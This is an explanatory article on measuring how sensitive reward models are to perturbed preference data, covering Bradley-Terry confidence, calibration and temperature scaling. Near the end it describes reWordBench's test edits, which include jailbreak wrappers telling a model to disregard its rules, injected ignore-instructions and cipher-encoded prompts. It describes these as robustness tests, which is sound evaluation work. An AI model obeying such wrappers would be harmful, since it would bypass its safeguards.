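# Measuring How Sensitive Reward Models Are to Changes in Preference Data

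## Reward models, preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry probability

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a number that stands in for human judgement of the answer. Developers of large language models rely on reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run generates far more answers than people could read, so the scores replace human ratings, and mistakes in the scores affect what the policy learns.

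Researchers train reward models on examples of human preference and test them on further examples of the same kind. A model's sensitivity to this data is how much its output changes when the examples change, for instance when someone adds typing errors to a prompt or swaps some of the labels. The output measured here is a probability calculated from the scores of two competing answers.

### Preference pairs

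People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, but they can often say which of two answers is better (Zhao, *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other as rejected. Public collections share this structure but otherwise differ widely. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes collections of 10,000 to 300,000 pairs, on subjects from computer code to casual chat, with answers from both people and language models.

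The choice of rejected answers affects what a reward model can learn. Zhao notes that if they are all obviously bad, the pairs may teach coarse habits of format or refusal but nothing subtle about truthfulness. If the two answers in a pair are nearly alike, the labels become noisy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as opinions that people form under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, and adds that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, so another annotator might well have reversed the label on roughly a quarter of such pairs.

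A plain label also leaves out how much better the chosen answer is. Annotators for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 did record this, using a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". But Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common practice is to reduce such ratings to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for strength of preference to its training objective, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

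### From two scores to a probability

To learn from the pairs, most developers assume a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each competitor $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the usual step is to write each strength as an exponential, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$ gives

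$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

The margin $m$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to the margin gives the preference confidence, which is the probability that the chosen answer wins.

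Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and a reward model gives the chosen answer 2.3 and the rejected answer 1.1. The margin is 1.2. Since $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.301, the preference confidence is 1/1.301, or about 0.77. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.2 and the confidence about 0.23. Equal scores give a confidence of exactly 0.5.

Scores of 102.3 and 101.1 would also give 0.77. Zhao proves the general point: adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability as it was. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 2.3 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer than a 1.1 on another. (Multiplying all the scores by a common factor, by contrast, does change the confidence.)

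Training searches for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. In practice this means minimizing, on average over the training pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The egg pair has a loss of 0.26. With the scores reversed, the loss would be 1.46, and the training algorithm would make a stronger correction. The strength of the correction depends on a factor of $1-\sigma(m)$ in the gradient, which determines the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the parameters. This factor approaches 1 when the rejected answer scores far higher, equals 0.5 when the scores are equal, and approaches 0 as a correct margin grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the factor as largest when the two scores are similar, which isn't quite right.

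A pair that the model ranks correctly by a very small margin still has a loss of nearly 0.69, so training keeps widening the margin. The loss therefore affects the size of the margin as well as its sign.

### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the software keeps the highest-scoring answer.

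In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of update mathematically. In its simplest case, the pull towards an answer is the answer's current probability multiplied by its advantage, where the advantage is the answer's score minus the policy's current average score.

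Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's probabilities and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. Zhao derives the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

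$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. No one computes this policy exactly, because no one can list every possible answer, but PPO and similar algorithms head towards it.

### Three kinds of reward model

**Scalar output head.** To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small linear layer that outputs one number. The new layer takes as input the model's internal representation of the answer's last token. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as $\mathbf{W}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{eos}}$, a weighted sum of the entries in that representation. Such models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

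**Judge.** Here a language model reads instructions, the prompt and both answers, often writes a short explanation, and finishes with a verdict token, "A" or "B". Zang and colleagues take the logarithm of each verdict token's probability as the score of the corresponding answer. If A is the chosen answer, then

$$m = \log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B}), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}.$$

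A judge that assigns a probability of 0.60 to "A" and 0.20 to "B", with the remainder on a tie or other tokens, has a preference confidence of 0.75. Because the judge reads both answers together, replacing one answer could change both probabilities. Some judges score one answer at a time. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge one answer and one criterion, then applies the logistic function to the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The result is a probability that the answer meets the criterion, not the probability that it beats another answer.

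Lambert writes that judges tend to trail scalar models on reward model benchmarks, but this is no longer always true. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter judge that reconsiders its first verdict averaged 82.9% accuracy on three benchmarks, while the best scalar model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 79.7%.

**Implicit reward.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy above, which one can also solve for the reward:

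$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. The difference then reflects how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. If training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.8 and the confidence is 0.69. When the reference model is unavailable, Zang and colleagues set its probabilities to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's probabilities.

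### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Shang and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience, since it requires only labels and no access to the "true" quality of an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair counts as correct when its preference confidence is above 0.5.

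A reward model that ranks two test pairs correctly, one with a confidence of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, has 100% accuracy on them. The margins behind those confidences are 0.04 and about 4.6. Reducing each margin by 0.1 would reverse the ranking in the first pair but only lower the second pair's confidence to 0.989. If instead a small change to the wording lowered the second pair's confidence to 0.51, the model would lose nearly all its ability to tell those two answers apart, but accuracy would still be 100%. Zang and colleagues track the confidence itself because a model can rank a pair correctly with "dangerously low confidence".

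Accuracy also hides differences among wrong rankings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and one with a loss that uses graded preferences. On a standard benchmark, the Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the graded-preference model misranked 282. In these errors, the rejected answer outscored the preferred one by an average of 3.827 points for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.501 for the graded-preference model. Some of that gap may be due to different score scales. Still, a margin of −3.827 in a Bradley-Terry model means a confidence of about 0.02 in the answer that people preferred, which counts the same in ranking accuracy as a confidence of 0.49.

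Predictions with larger margins also tend to be more accurate. Zhu and colleagues sorted a judge's predictions on a large preference dataset by the gap between its verdict-token log-probabilities, and found that accuracy rose steeply with the gap. This doesn't mean that the judge's confidence is calibrated, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.77 are right 77% of the time. *WildReward* (2026), for example, rescales the margins before checking calibration.

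Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several. This seems correct for best-of-N sampling, since any change to the scores that keeps their order selects the same answer. It is less convincing for RLHF with a penalty, where the size of the margin also affects the policy. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and $\beta = 1$, then by Zhao's formula the best policy produces the better and worse answers in a ratio of $e^m$ to 1, where $m$ is the margin. When the policy writes one of the two, it writes the better answer about 51% of the time with a margin of 0.04, and about 99% of the time with a margin of 4.6.

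### Two ways to change the data

An experimenter can keep the reward model fixed and edit the test pairs. Zang and colleagues did this with 26 existing reward models. They scored a set of test pairs, applied ten kinds of edit, and scored the edited pairs with the same model. The edits included adding random typing errors to the prompt and translating the answers into another language. Because the model's parameters don't change, any change in a pair's confidence must come from the edit.

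Alternatively, the experimenter can train a new reward model on changed pairs and keep the test pairs the same, so that only the model's parameters differ. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in part of the training data, trained reward models of between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the result, and compared their confidence on unaltered test pairs. Some of the difference in confidence may be due to chance, because two training runs on the same data rarely end with the same parameters, and repeating the runs is a natural way to estimate how much.

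Good results in one experiment are weak evidence of good results in the other. A reward model's confidence may stay steady when a prompt contains typing errors, yet still result from badly labelled training pairs. Changing the training pairs also takes more computation than editing test pairs, because it requires training a new model for every version of the data rather than running a second round of scoring with a finished model.

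## Calculating the change in confidence for one pair

An experimenter who edits the test pairs or retrains the model gets two margins for each test pair: $m$ before the perturbation (the deliberate change to the text or labels) and $m'$ after it. The logistic function converts these to confidences, $p = \sigma(m)$ and $p' = \sigma(m')$. There are several ways to compare the values before and after, and which pair changed most can depend on the method.

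### Four measures

Zang and colleagues subtract the second confidence from the first, pair by pair, and keep the sign. The result is the confidence drop:

$$D = p - p' = \sigma(m) - \sigma(m').$$

A positive drop means confidence in the chosen answer fell, and a negative drop means it rose. The absolute drop, $|D|$, gives the size of the change. A preference flip occurs when $m$ and $m'$ have opposite signs, meaning the model now scores the other answer higher.

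The change in margin, $m - m'$, is calculated without the logistic function. It is also the change in log-odds, because the odds that the chosen answer wins are $p/(1-p) = e^m$, which makes the margin the logarithm of the odds. For example, a confidence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and a margin of about 1.1. If the margin falls by 0.6, the odds fall to 55% of their previous value, whatever that value was.

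Suppose an experimenter adds typing errors to three prompts, which ask for a poem, an email and the answer to a sum.

| Pair | Margin | Confidence | Confidence drop | Change in margin | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 0.4 to −0.2 | 0.599 to 0.450 | 0.149 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Email | 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.731 to 0.599 | 0.132 | 0.6 | No |
| Sum | 6 to 3 | 0.998 to 0.953 | 0.045 | 3.0 | No |

The poem pair has the largest confidence drop and the only flip. But its margin changed by the same amount as the email pair's, and the sum pair's margin changed by five times that amount.

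A count of flips leaves out the email pair, although its confidence fell almost as far as the poem pair's. It also includes trivial changes, such as a margin falling from 0.01 to −0.01, which lowers confidence by only 0.005. Flips also happen in both directions, so if the typing errors turn 50 correct rankings into wrong ones and 50 wrong rankings into correct ones, 100 pairs have flipped but ranking accuracy is unchanged.

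Averaging the signed drop can hide changes that cancel out. If confidence falls by 0.2 in half the pairs and rises by 0.2 in the other half, the mean drop is zero, while the mean absolute drop is 0.2. But the absolute drop is never negative, so random variation between two training runs is enough to make its average positive. A large average also doesn't show whether confidence in the chosen answers rose or fell.

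None of the four measures shows which answer's score moved. The email pair's margin would fall by 0.6 if the chosen answer lost 0.6 points, if the rejected answer gained 0.6, or if both gained but the rejected answer gained 0.6 more.

### Saturation

The sum pair has the largest change in margin and the smallest confidence drop because the logistic function is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is

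$$\frac{d\sigma}{dm} = \sigma(m)\,[1-\sigma(m)] = p(1-p).$$

The slope is largest at a confidence of 0.5, where it is 0.25. It is 0.197 at 0.731, where the email pair starts, and about 0.0025 at 0.998, where the sum pair starts. For a small change, the confidence drop is roughly this slope times the change in margin. The approximation fails for a large change because the slope changes along the way. For the sum pair, the starting slope gives a drop of 0.007, about a sixth of the true drop.

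A fall of $\delta$ in the margin lowers confidence most when the margin goes from $\delta/2$ to $-\delta/2$, which gives a drop of $\tanh(\delta/4)$. For a fall of 0.6, this maximum is 0.149, and the drop for the poem pair is only slightly smaller. For a fall of 3, the maximum is 0.635, which occurs when the margin goes from 1.5 to −1.5. The same three-point fall can therefore lower confidence by 0.045 for one pair and by 14 times as much for another.

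Whether this is a defect depends on how the scores are used. Someone who only wants to know which answer is better can ignore the difference between 0.998 and 0.953. But the odds in favour of the chosen answer have fallen from about 403 to 1 to about 20 to 1, and the probability of the worse answer winning has risen 19-fold, from 0.25% to 4.7%. In RLHF with a penalty, where the size of the margin affects the policy, this change could make the worse answer much more common.

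By default, the judge built by Zhu and colleagues accepts its first verdict if the log-probabilities of the two verdict tokens differ by at least 5. Otherwise, it writes a short reflection before deciding. If the sum pair's margins came from this judge, the typing errors would have made it write a reflection for an easy case.

Using the change in margin avoids saturation but can exaggerate changes that hardly matter. A fall from 12 to 9 counts as much as a fall from 1.5 to −1.5, though it lowers confidence by only 0.0001, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. Log-odds also become infinite when software rounds a probability to 0 or 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a decision model called Jev that returns probabilities to two decimal places and gives one option exactly 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers. A useful change in margin can't be calculated from two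 such answers. Anyone measuring changes in margin should therefore save the raw scores or log-probabilities.

### Dependence on the scale of the scores

Doubling or halving all of a model's scores doesn't change any rankings or flips, but it greatly changes the drops in confidence.

| Pair | Drop with halved scores | Drop with original scores | Drop with doubled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 0.075 | 0.149 | 0.289 |
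| Email | 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.191 |
| Sum | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| Mean | 0.094 | 0.109 | 0.161 |

The sum pair has the largest drop when the scores are halved but a negligible drop when they are doubled. Doubling the scores also raises the mean drop to about one and a half times its original value. An experimenter comparing the original model with the doubled one would therefore call the doubled one more sensitive, although the two agree on every ranking.

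Using the paired effect size, which is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, doesn't remove the problem. For these three pairs, the effect size falls from 1.95 to 1.10 when the scores double.

A researcher can double the margins of a DPO model by doubling $\beta$, a factor they choose that scales the model's implicit reward. For example, a pair with a margin of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$ has a margin of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.83 at $\beta = 0.2$, with no change to the policy being scored.

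Some reward models are not trained to produce scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. *WildReward* trains its models on users' reactions in real conversations, using four levels of satisfaction, so their scores run from 1 to 4. No margin can exceed 3, and in practice most are far smaller. In one test, about half of the predictions had margins above 0.2, and 87% of those were correct. The plain logistic function turns a margin of 0.2 into a confidence of 0.55, which is far too low given that accuracy.

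Ordinary Bradley-Terry training constrains the spread of the rewards but not their zero point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that the loss leaves the absolute scale of the rewards unconstrained, which is true only of the zero point. Larger margins reduce the loss on correctly ranked pairs and increase it on misranked ones, so when the training set includes some misranked pairs, there is a spread that minimizes the loss. That spread may not be the best one for new pairs, and a model that overfits its training data will have margins that are too large.

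In their main analysis, Zang and colleagues apply the logistic function to the raw scores of all 26 models, which include scalar models, judges and DPO models. Comparisons between perturbations within one model mostly avoid the scale problem, though saturation still affects which pairs count most. When one model's confidence falls further than another's, some of the gap may come from differences in the size of their scores.

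### Shifts that both answers share

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the confidences nor the confidence drops, because the constant cancels in the margin.

The same cancellation hides some effects of a perturbation. If typing errors in the prompt lower the two answers' scores from 2.3 and 1.1 to 0.3 and −0.9, the margin is still 1.2. The confidence drop and the change in margin are both zero, and there is no flip, even though both scores fell by 2.0.

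Similarly, suppose a judge first assigns a probability of 0.60 to "A" and 0.20 to "B". After the perturbation, it assigns 0.30 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and the remaining 0.60 to "tie". The confidence calculated from "A" and "B" alone is 0.75 both times, even though the judge has become much less likely to choose a winner.

A shared shift makes no difference to best-of-N sampling, because the same answer still scores highest. It also doesn't change the best policy in RLHF with a penalty, because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 absorbs it. It does matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to keep only the best-scoring part of a dataset.

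In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much the part of the score shared by all answers to a prompt matters. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and used six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of all the answers. Then they subtracted from every score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. This left the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selection, and the average helpfulness rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The shared part of the score therefore contains useful information, and a perturbation could destroy it without lowering confidence in any pair. Recording the average change in the two scores alongside the change in margin would reveal this and requires no further scoring.

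### Calibration

A confidence drop of 0.15 is easier to interpret if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its confidences match how often people prefer the favoured answer. For example, among all the pairs where a calibrated model assigns the favoured answer an 80% probability of winning, people prefer that answer 80% of the time.

The favoured answer here is the one with the higher score, whether or not people chose it. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) uses the larger of the two answers' probabilities, $\max(p, 1-p)$. *Preference* confidence doesn't work here because it always refers to the chosen answer, which by definition wins every time.

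Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out, and implies nothing about any single answer. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06.

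A model that is right 75% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.75 for every pair has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for easy and hard pairs. Researchers therefore often add a measure that also improves when a model separates easy pairs from hard ones, such as the Brier score, which is the average of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence in the answer that people preferred.

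People also disagree about which answer is better, so there may be no single right answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) therefore trains automated judges to match the share of annotators who prefer an answer. If seven out of ten annotators prefer it, the ideal confidence is 0.7.

Ordinary reward models seem to be poor at lowering their confidence when annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotations per pair, and found that annotators disagreed over the better answer in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements came from matters such as length, format and vague prompts, rather than carelessness. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model had an average confidence of 0.84 in its favoured answer when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 0.76 when most of them had called the pair a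 tie.

A perturbation that lowers confidence in such a pair by 0.21, from 0.76 to 0.55, moves the model closer to human opinion. More generally, if typing errors reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, a calibrated model should become less confident, so steady confidence would be a fault.

### What recent studies have found about reward models

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (2025). In most of this benchmark, a reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of which is correct. Thies and colleagues converted the four scores into each answer's probability of being best, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two competitors. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest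 for the overall benchmark score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in those two categories can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

This evidence about preference confidence is useful but indirect, because choosing the best of four answers is a different task from comparing two. In the same paper, Thies and colleagues prove that good calibration on small groups of items, such as pairs, doesn't in general imply good calibration on top choices, or vice versa.

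The score scale is also a concern because the calculation pools the probabilities of all four answers. A model with nearly equal scores would give each answer a probability of about 0.25, be right about 25% of the time and have almost no calibration error. The formula as printed divides each raw score by the sum of the four, so scores of 2, 1, −1 and −1 would produce "probabilities" of 2, 1, −1 and −1. The actual calculation presumably exponentiated the scores first, as the paper does for its other Plackett-Luce models.

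Training on ordered levels of quality may improve calibration. *WildReward* fitted a logistic curve to the margins on half of a benchmark and found a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. If ArmoRM had its own fitted curve, as the comparison implies, score scale alone does not explain the gap. The paper describes the curve's input as the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, but it must have been the absolute difference, since the sign already shows whether the prediction was right.

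*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge designed to give accurate probabilities with a scalar model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Every method got the same number of labelled examples for calibration. On a benchmark with one answer per item, the judge's probabilities were better with no labels than the scalar model's were with 1,600. The scalar model did better on benchmarks made of preference pairs, the format it was trained on. A preference-trained model's probabilities are therefore best in comparisons like those used to calculate confidence drops.

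### Fitting a temperature

Since a model's scale affects its confidence drops, a natural remedy is to put every model on the same scale first. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all of a model's margins by a positive number $T$, the temperature, so that the confidence becomes $\sigma(m/T)$. The experimenter chooses the $T$ that makes a held-out set of human choices most probable:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(m_i/T).$$

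A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1. Neither changes a ranking.

$T$ can be interpreted as the scale of the random part of the difference between two answers' scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each answer's score as random, so the preference probability is the chance that the chosen answer's score is higher. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the random part of the difference follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. Fitting a temperature lets the data determine the scale.

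Suppose a model's margins on the held-out pairs are all 2 or −2, and it ranks 80% of the pairs correctly. The plain logistic function gives its favoured answers a confidence of 0.88. To lower that to 0.80, $2/T$ must equal $\log 4$, so $T$ is about 1.44. If we apply this temperature to the poem, email and sum pairs, their confidence drops, which had ranged from 0.045 to 0.149, become almost equal at 0.104, 0.098 and 0.096.

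Temperature fitting also completely removes the effect of doubling. If every $m_i$ doubles, doubling $T$ leaves each term of the sum unchanged, so the fitted temperature doubles too. The poem pair's margins of 0.8 and −0.4 in the doubled model therefore have the same adjusted values as before, and its confidence drop is the same too.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used human votes between pairs of answers to fit one temperature to each of eight language-model judges. Each judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the average difference in grades served as the margin. The fitted multipliers, equivalent to $1/T$, ranged from 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.60 for Qwen3.5-27B, so all eight judges were overconfident on the raw scale. The plain logistic function turns a two-point margin into a confidence of 0.88. With the fitted multipliers,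 the same margin gives about 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.77 for Qwen3.5-27B. For a third judge, Qwen3-32B, the fit reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03.

Kargi and Salinas then estimated the strength of 55 language models using the calibrated probabilities instead of plain wins and losses. The average error across the judges fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, and the order of the models hardly changed. The same arithmetic applies to scalar reward models, although these judges are not scalar reward models themselves.

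A fair comparison requires fitting each model's temperature to the same human choices, and those choices must not overlap with the pairs used to measure sensitivity. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fits a temperature for each scorer on 11,026 pairs and evaluates on 11,535 others.

When test pairs are edited, the experimenter should also fit the temperature on unedited pairs and use it both before and after the edit. If an edit halves every margin, refitting on the edited pairs would halve the temperature too and hide the drop in confidence. For retrained models, it is less clear whether to use one temperature or fit one for each model. With a shared temperature, the result includes any overall loss of confidence. Separate temperatures remove that loss and leave only changes in how the model tells pairs apart. It seems sensible to report both results.

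A single temperature can't fix every calibration problem. If the model ranks every held-out pair correctly, no best temperature exists, because lowering it always improves the fit. A temperature also can't correct probabilities that software has already rounded to 1.00. A fit on one subject may also be wrong for another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fitted a scale and a shift on mathematics problems and applied them to four other subjects. On all four, this improved the calibration of the paper's own judge but worsened that of an ordinary judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that the scores drift as RLHF changes the policy, so a fit from early in training can become invalid later.

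More flexible methods are less suited to measuring sensitivity. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score individual steps of reasoning, describes isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. A change in margin within a flat section of this function gives a confidence drop of exactly zero, while a tiny change across a jump can give a large one.

### Choosing a measure

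If the reward model will only be used to pick the best of several answers, flips are the changes that matter, and the experimenter should report them separately for each direction. The experimenter can also compare flips across models without calibration, though models with smaller margins flip more easily.

The signed confidence drop is the natural measure of how a perturbation affects the probabilities a single model outputs. The absolute drop is useful alongside it because increases and decreases in confidence can cancel in the signed measure. Comparing several models requires first setting a separate temperature for each.

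The change in margin is better suited to predicting effects on RLHF with a penalty. The best policy's odds of writing the chosen answer instead of the rejected one are proportional to $e^{m/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A fall in the margin from $m$ to $m'$ therefore multiplies those odds by $e^{-(m-m')/\beta}$, regardless of the reward model's initial confidence. With $\beta = 1$, the odds fall by a factor of 20 for the sum pair and less than 2 for the poem pair, even though confidence drops more for the poem pair.

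Without human choices to fit a temperature, an experimenter can still divide the change in margin by a quantity on the model's own scale, such as its typical margin on unedited pairs. For questions with several correct answers, *RewardBench 2* similarly checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. Doubling all the scores doubles both gaps, so the result stays the same. The rescaled change in margin can be compared across models, but it isn't a probability, so it can't show how many human choices the model would now get wrong.

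## Editing evaluation pairs without changing which answer is better

An experimenter can build a test set by editing the text of existing preference pairs and keeping the original labels. The reward model then scores both the original and edited pairs. The labels remain valid only if the edit is ranking-preserving, meaning that the answer people preferred is still the better one. If the edit makes the two answers equally good, the model should become less confident in its preference.

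*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits the pairs in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, in 28 ways. The ten edits by Zang and colleagues overlap with these but focus more on the style of the answers.

### Prompts, both answers or one answer

If an edit changes only the prompt and the request stays the same, an ideal reward model should keep the same margin between the two answers' scores. Both scores may rise or fall by the same amount, since the margin is the difference between them.

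Small edits can change what a prompt asks for. An example pair from Wu and colleagues has the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected answer lists sharks, whales and dolphins. One of their edits deletes a random word, in this case "live", and the chosen answer is still better. Deleting "two" would have removed the most obvious reason for preferring it.

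An edit that affects both answers can make them worse, as long as it does so equally. For example, quotation marks around both answers look odd, so a sensible reward model might lower each score by 0.5 points, leaving the margin and the confidence unchanged.

Editing only one answer is the strictest case, because that answer must stay exactly as good as it was. In the egg example, putting quotation marks around only the chosen answer would reduce the margin from 1.2 to 0.7 and the confidence from 0.77 to 0.67. That drop would be reasonable, so it wouldn't count against the model.

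### Keeping the meaning or only the ranking

Quotation marks leave the meaning of an answer intact but arguably make its style worse. Wu and colleagues use this example to separate two standards. Write $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ for the edited prompt and answer. If an edit preserves everything that matters, an ideal model should give each answer nearly the same score as before:

$$r(x,y) \approx r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}).$$

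Few edits are that clean, so they mainly test a weaker requirement, that the order of the two answers stays the same:

$$r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r) \iff r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_c) > r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_r).$$

When counting preference flips, it is enough to assume that an edit preserves which answer is better, but measuring confidence drops requires a stronger assumption. Typing errors that make both answers tiresome to read may leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. A calibrated model's confidence should then fall. To treat a confidence drop as a fault, the experimenter must also assume that the edit didn't change how strongly people prefer the chosen answer. This is plausible for extra spaces around punctuation, but much less so for a translation into a language the user didn't ask for.

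### The 28 edits in reWordBench

Nine of the edits insert the original text into a fixed template. They include ten quotation marks on each side, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle or link, and five repetitions of empty phrases such as "and true is true". Two more place a copy of the chosen answer before or after the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. The last two encode the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 or by 2 places, and add an explanation of the cipher. (The printed explanation for the two-place cipher describes a shift of 13. If the benchmark used that wording, the prompt contained a false key.)

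Ten edits are naturalistic, meaning that they imitate noise in real inputs:

- Llama 3 70B paraphrases the text.
- Translation software takes it from English to Spanish and back, five times over.
- Speech software reads it aloud and transcribes the recording.
- A script replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е".
- Another script swaps neighbouring letters in half of the words. Four variants substitute, insert or delete one letter in 30% of the words, with one of them choosing substitutes from nearby keys.
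- The last edit deletes one word from the prompt and one from each answer.

Wu and colleagues leave mathematics and code out of the naturalistic edits, presumably because one wrong character can ruin a formula or a program.

The remaining edits target code, mathematics and safety. For Python programs, one edit shortens the code without changing what it does. Another adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the chosen program and "# good" to every line of the rejected one, and a milder version adds "# bad" to both programs. A fourth edit appends each program to the other. The appended code never runs because every program in this part of the benchmark ends with a return statement.

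In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen answer always presents the result in a box and the rejected answer always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could learn to favour boxes. The mathematics edit swaps the two formats. The safety edit wraps harmful requests in popular "jailbreak" prompts, which tell a model to disregard its rules. The refusal should still be the better answer.

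| Type | Before | After |
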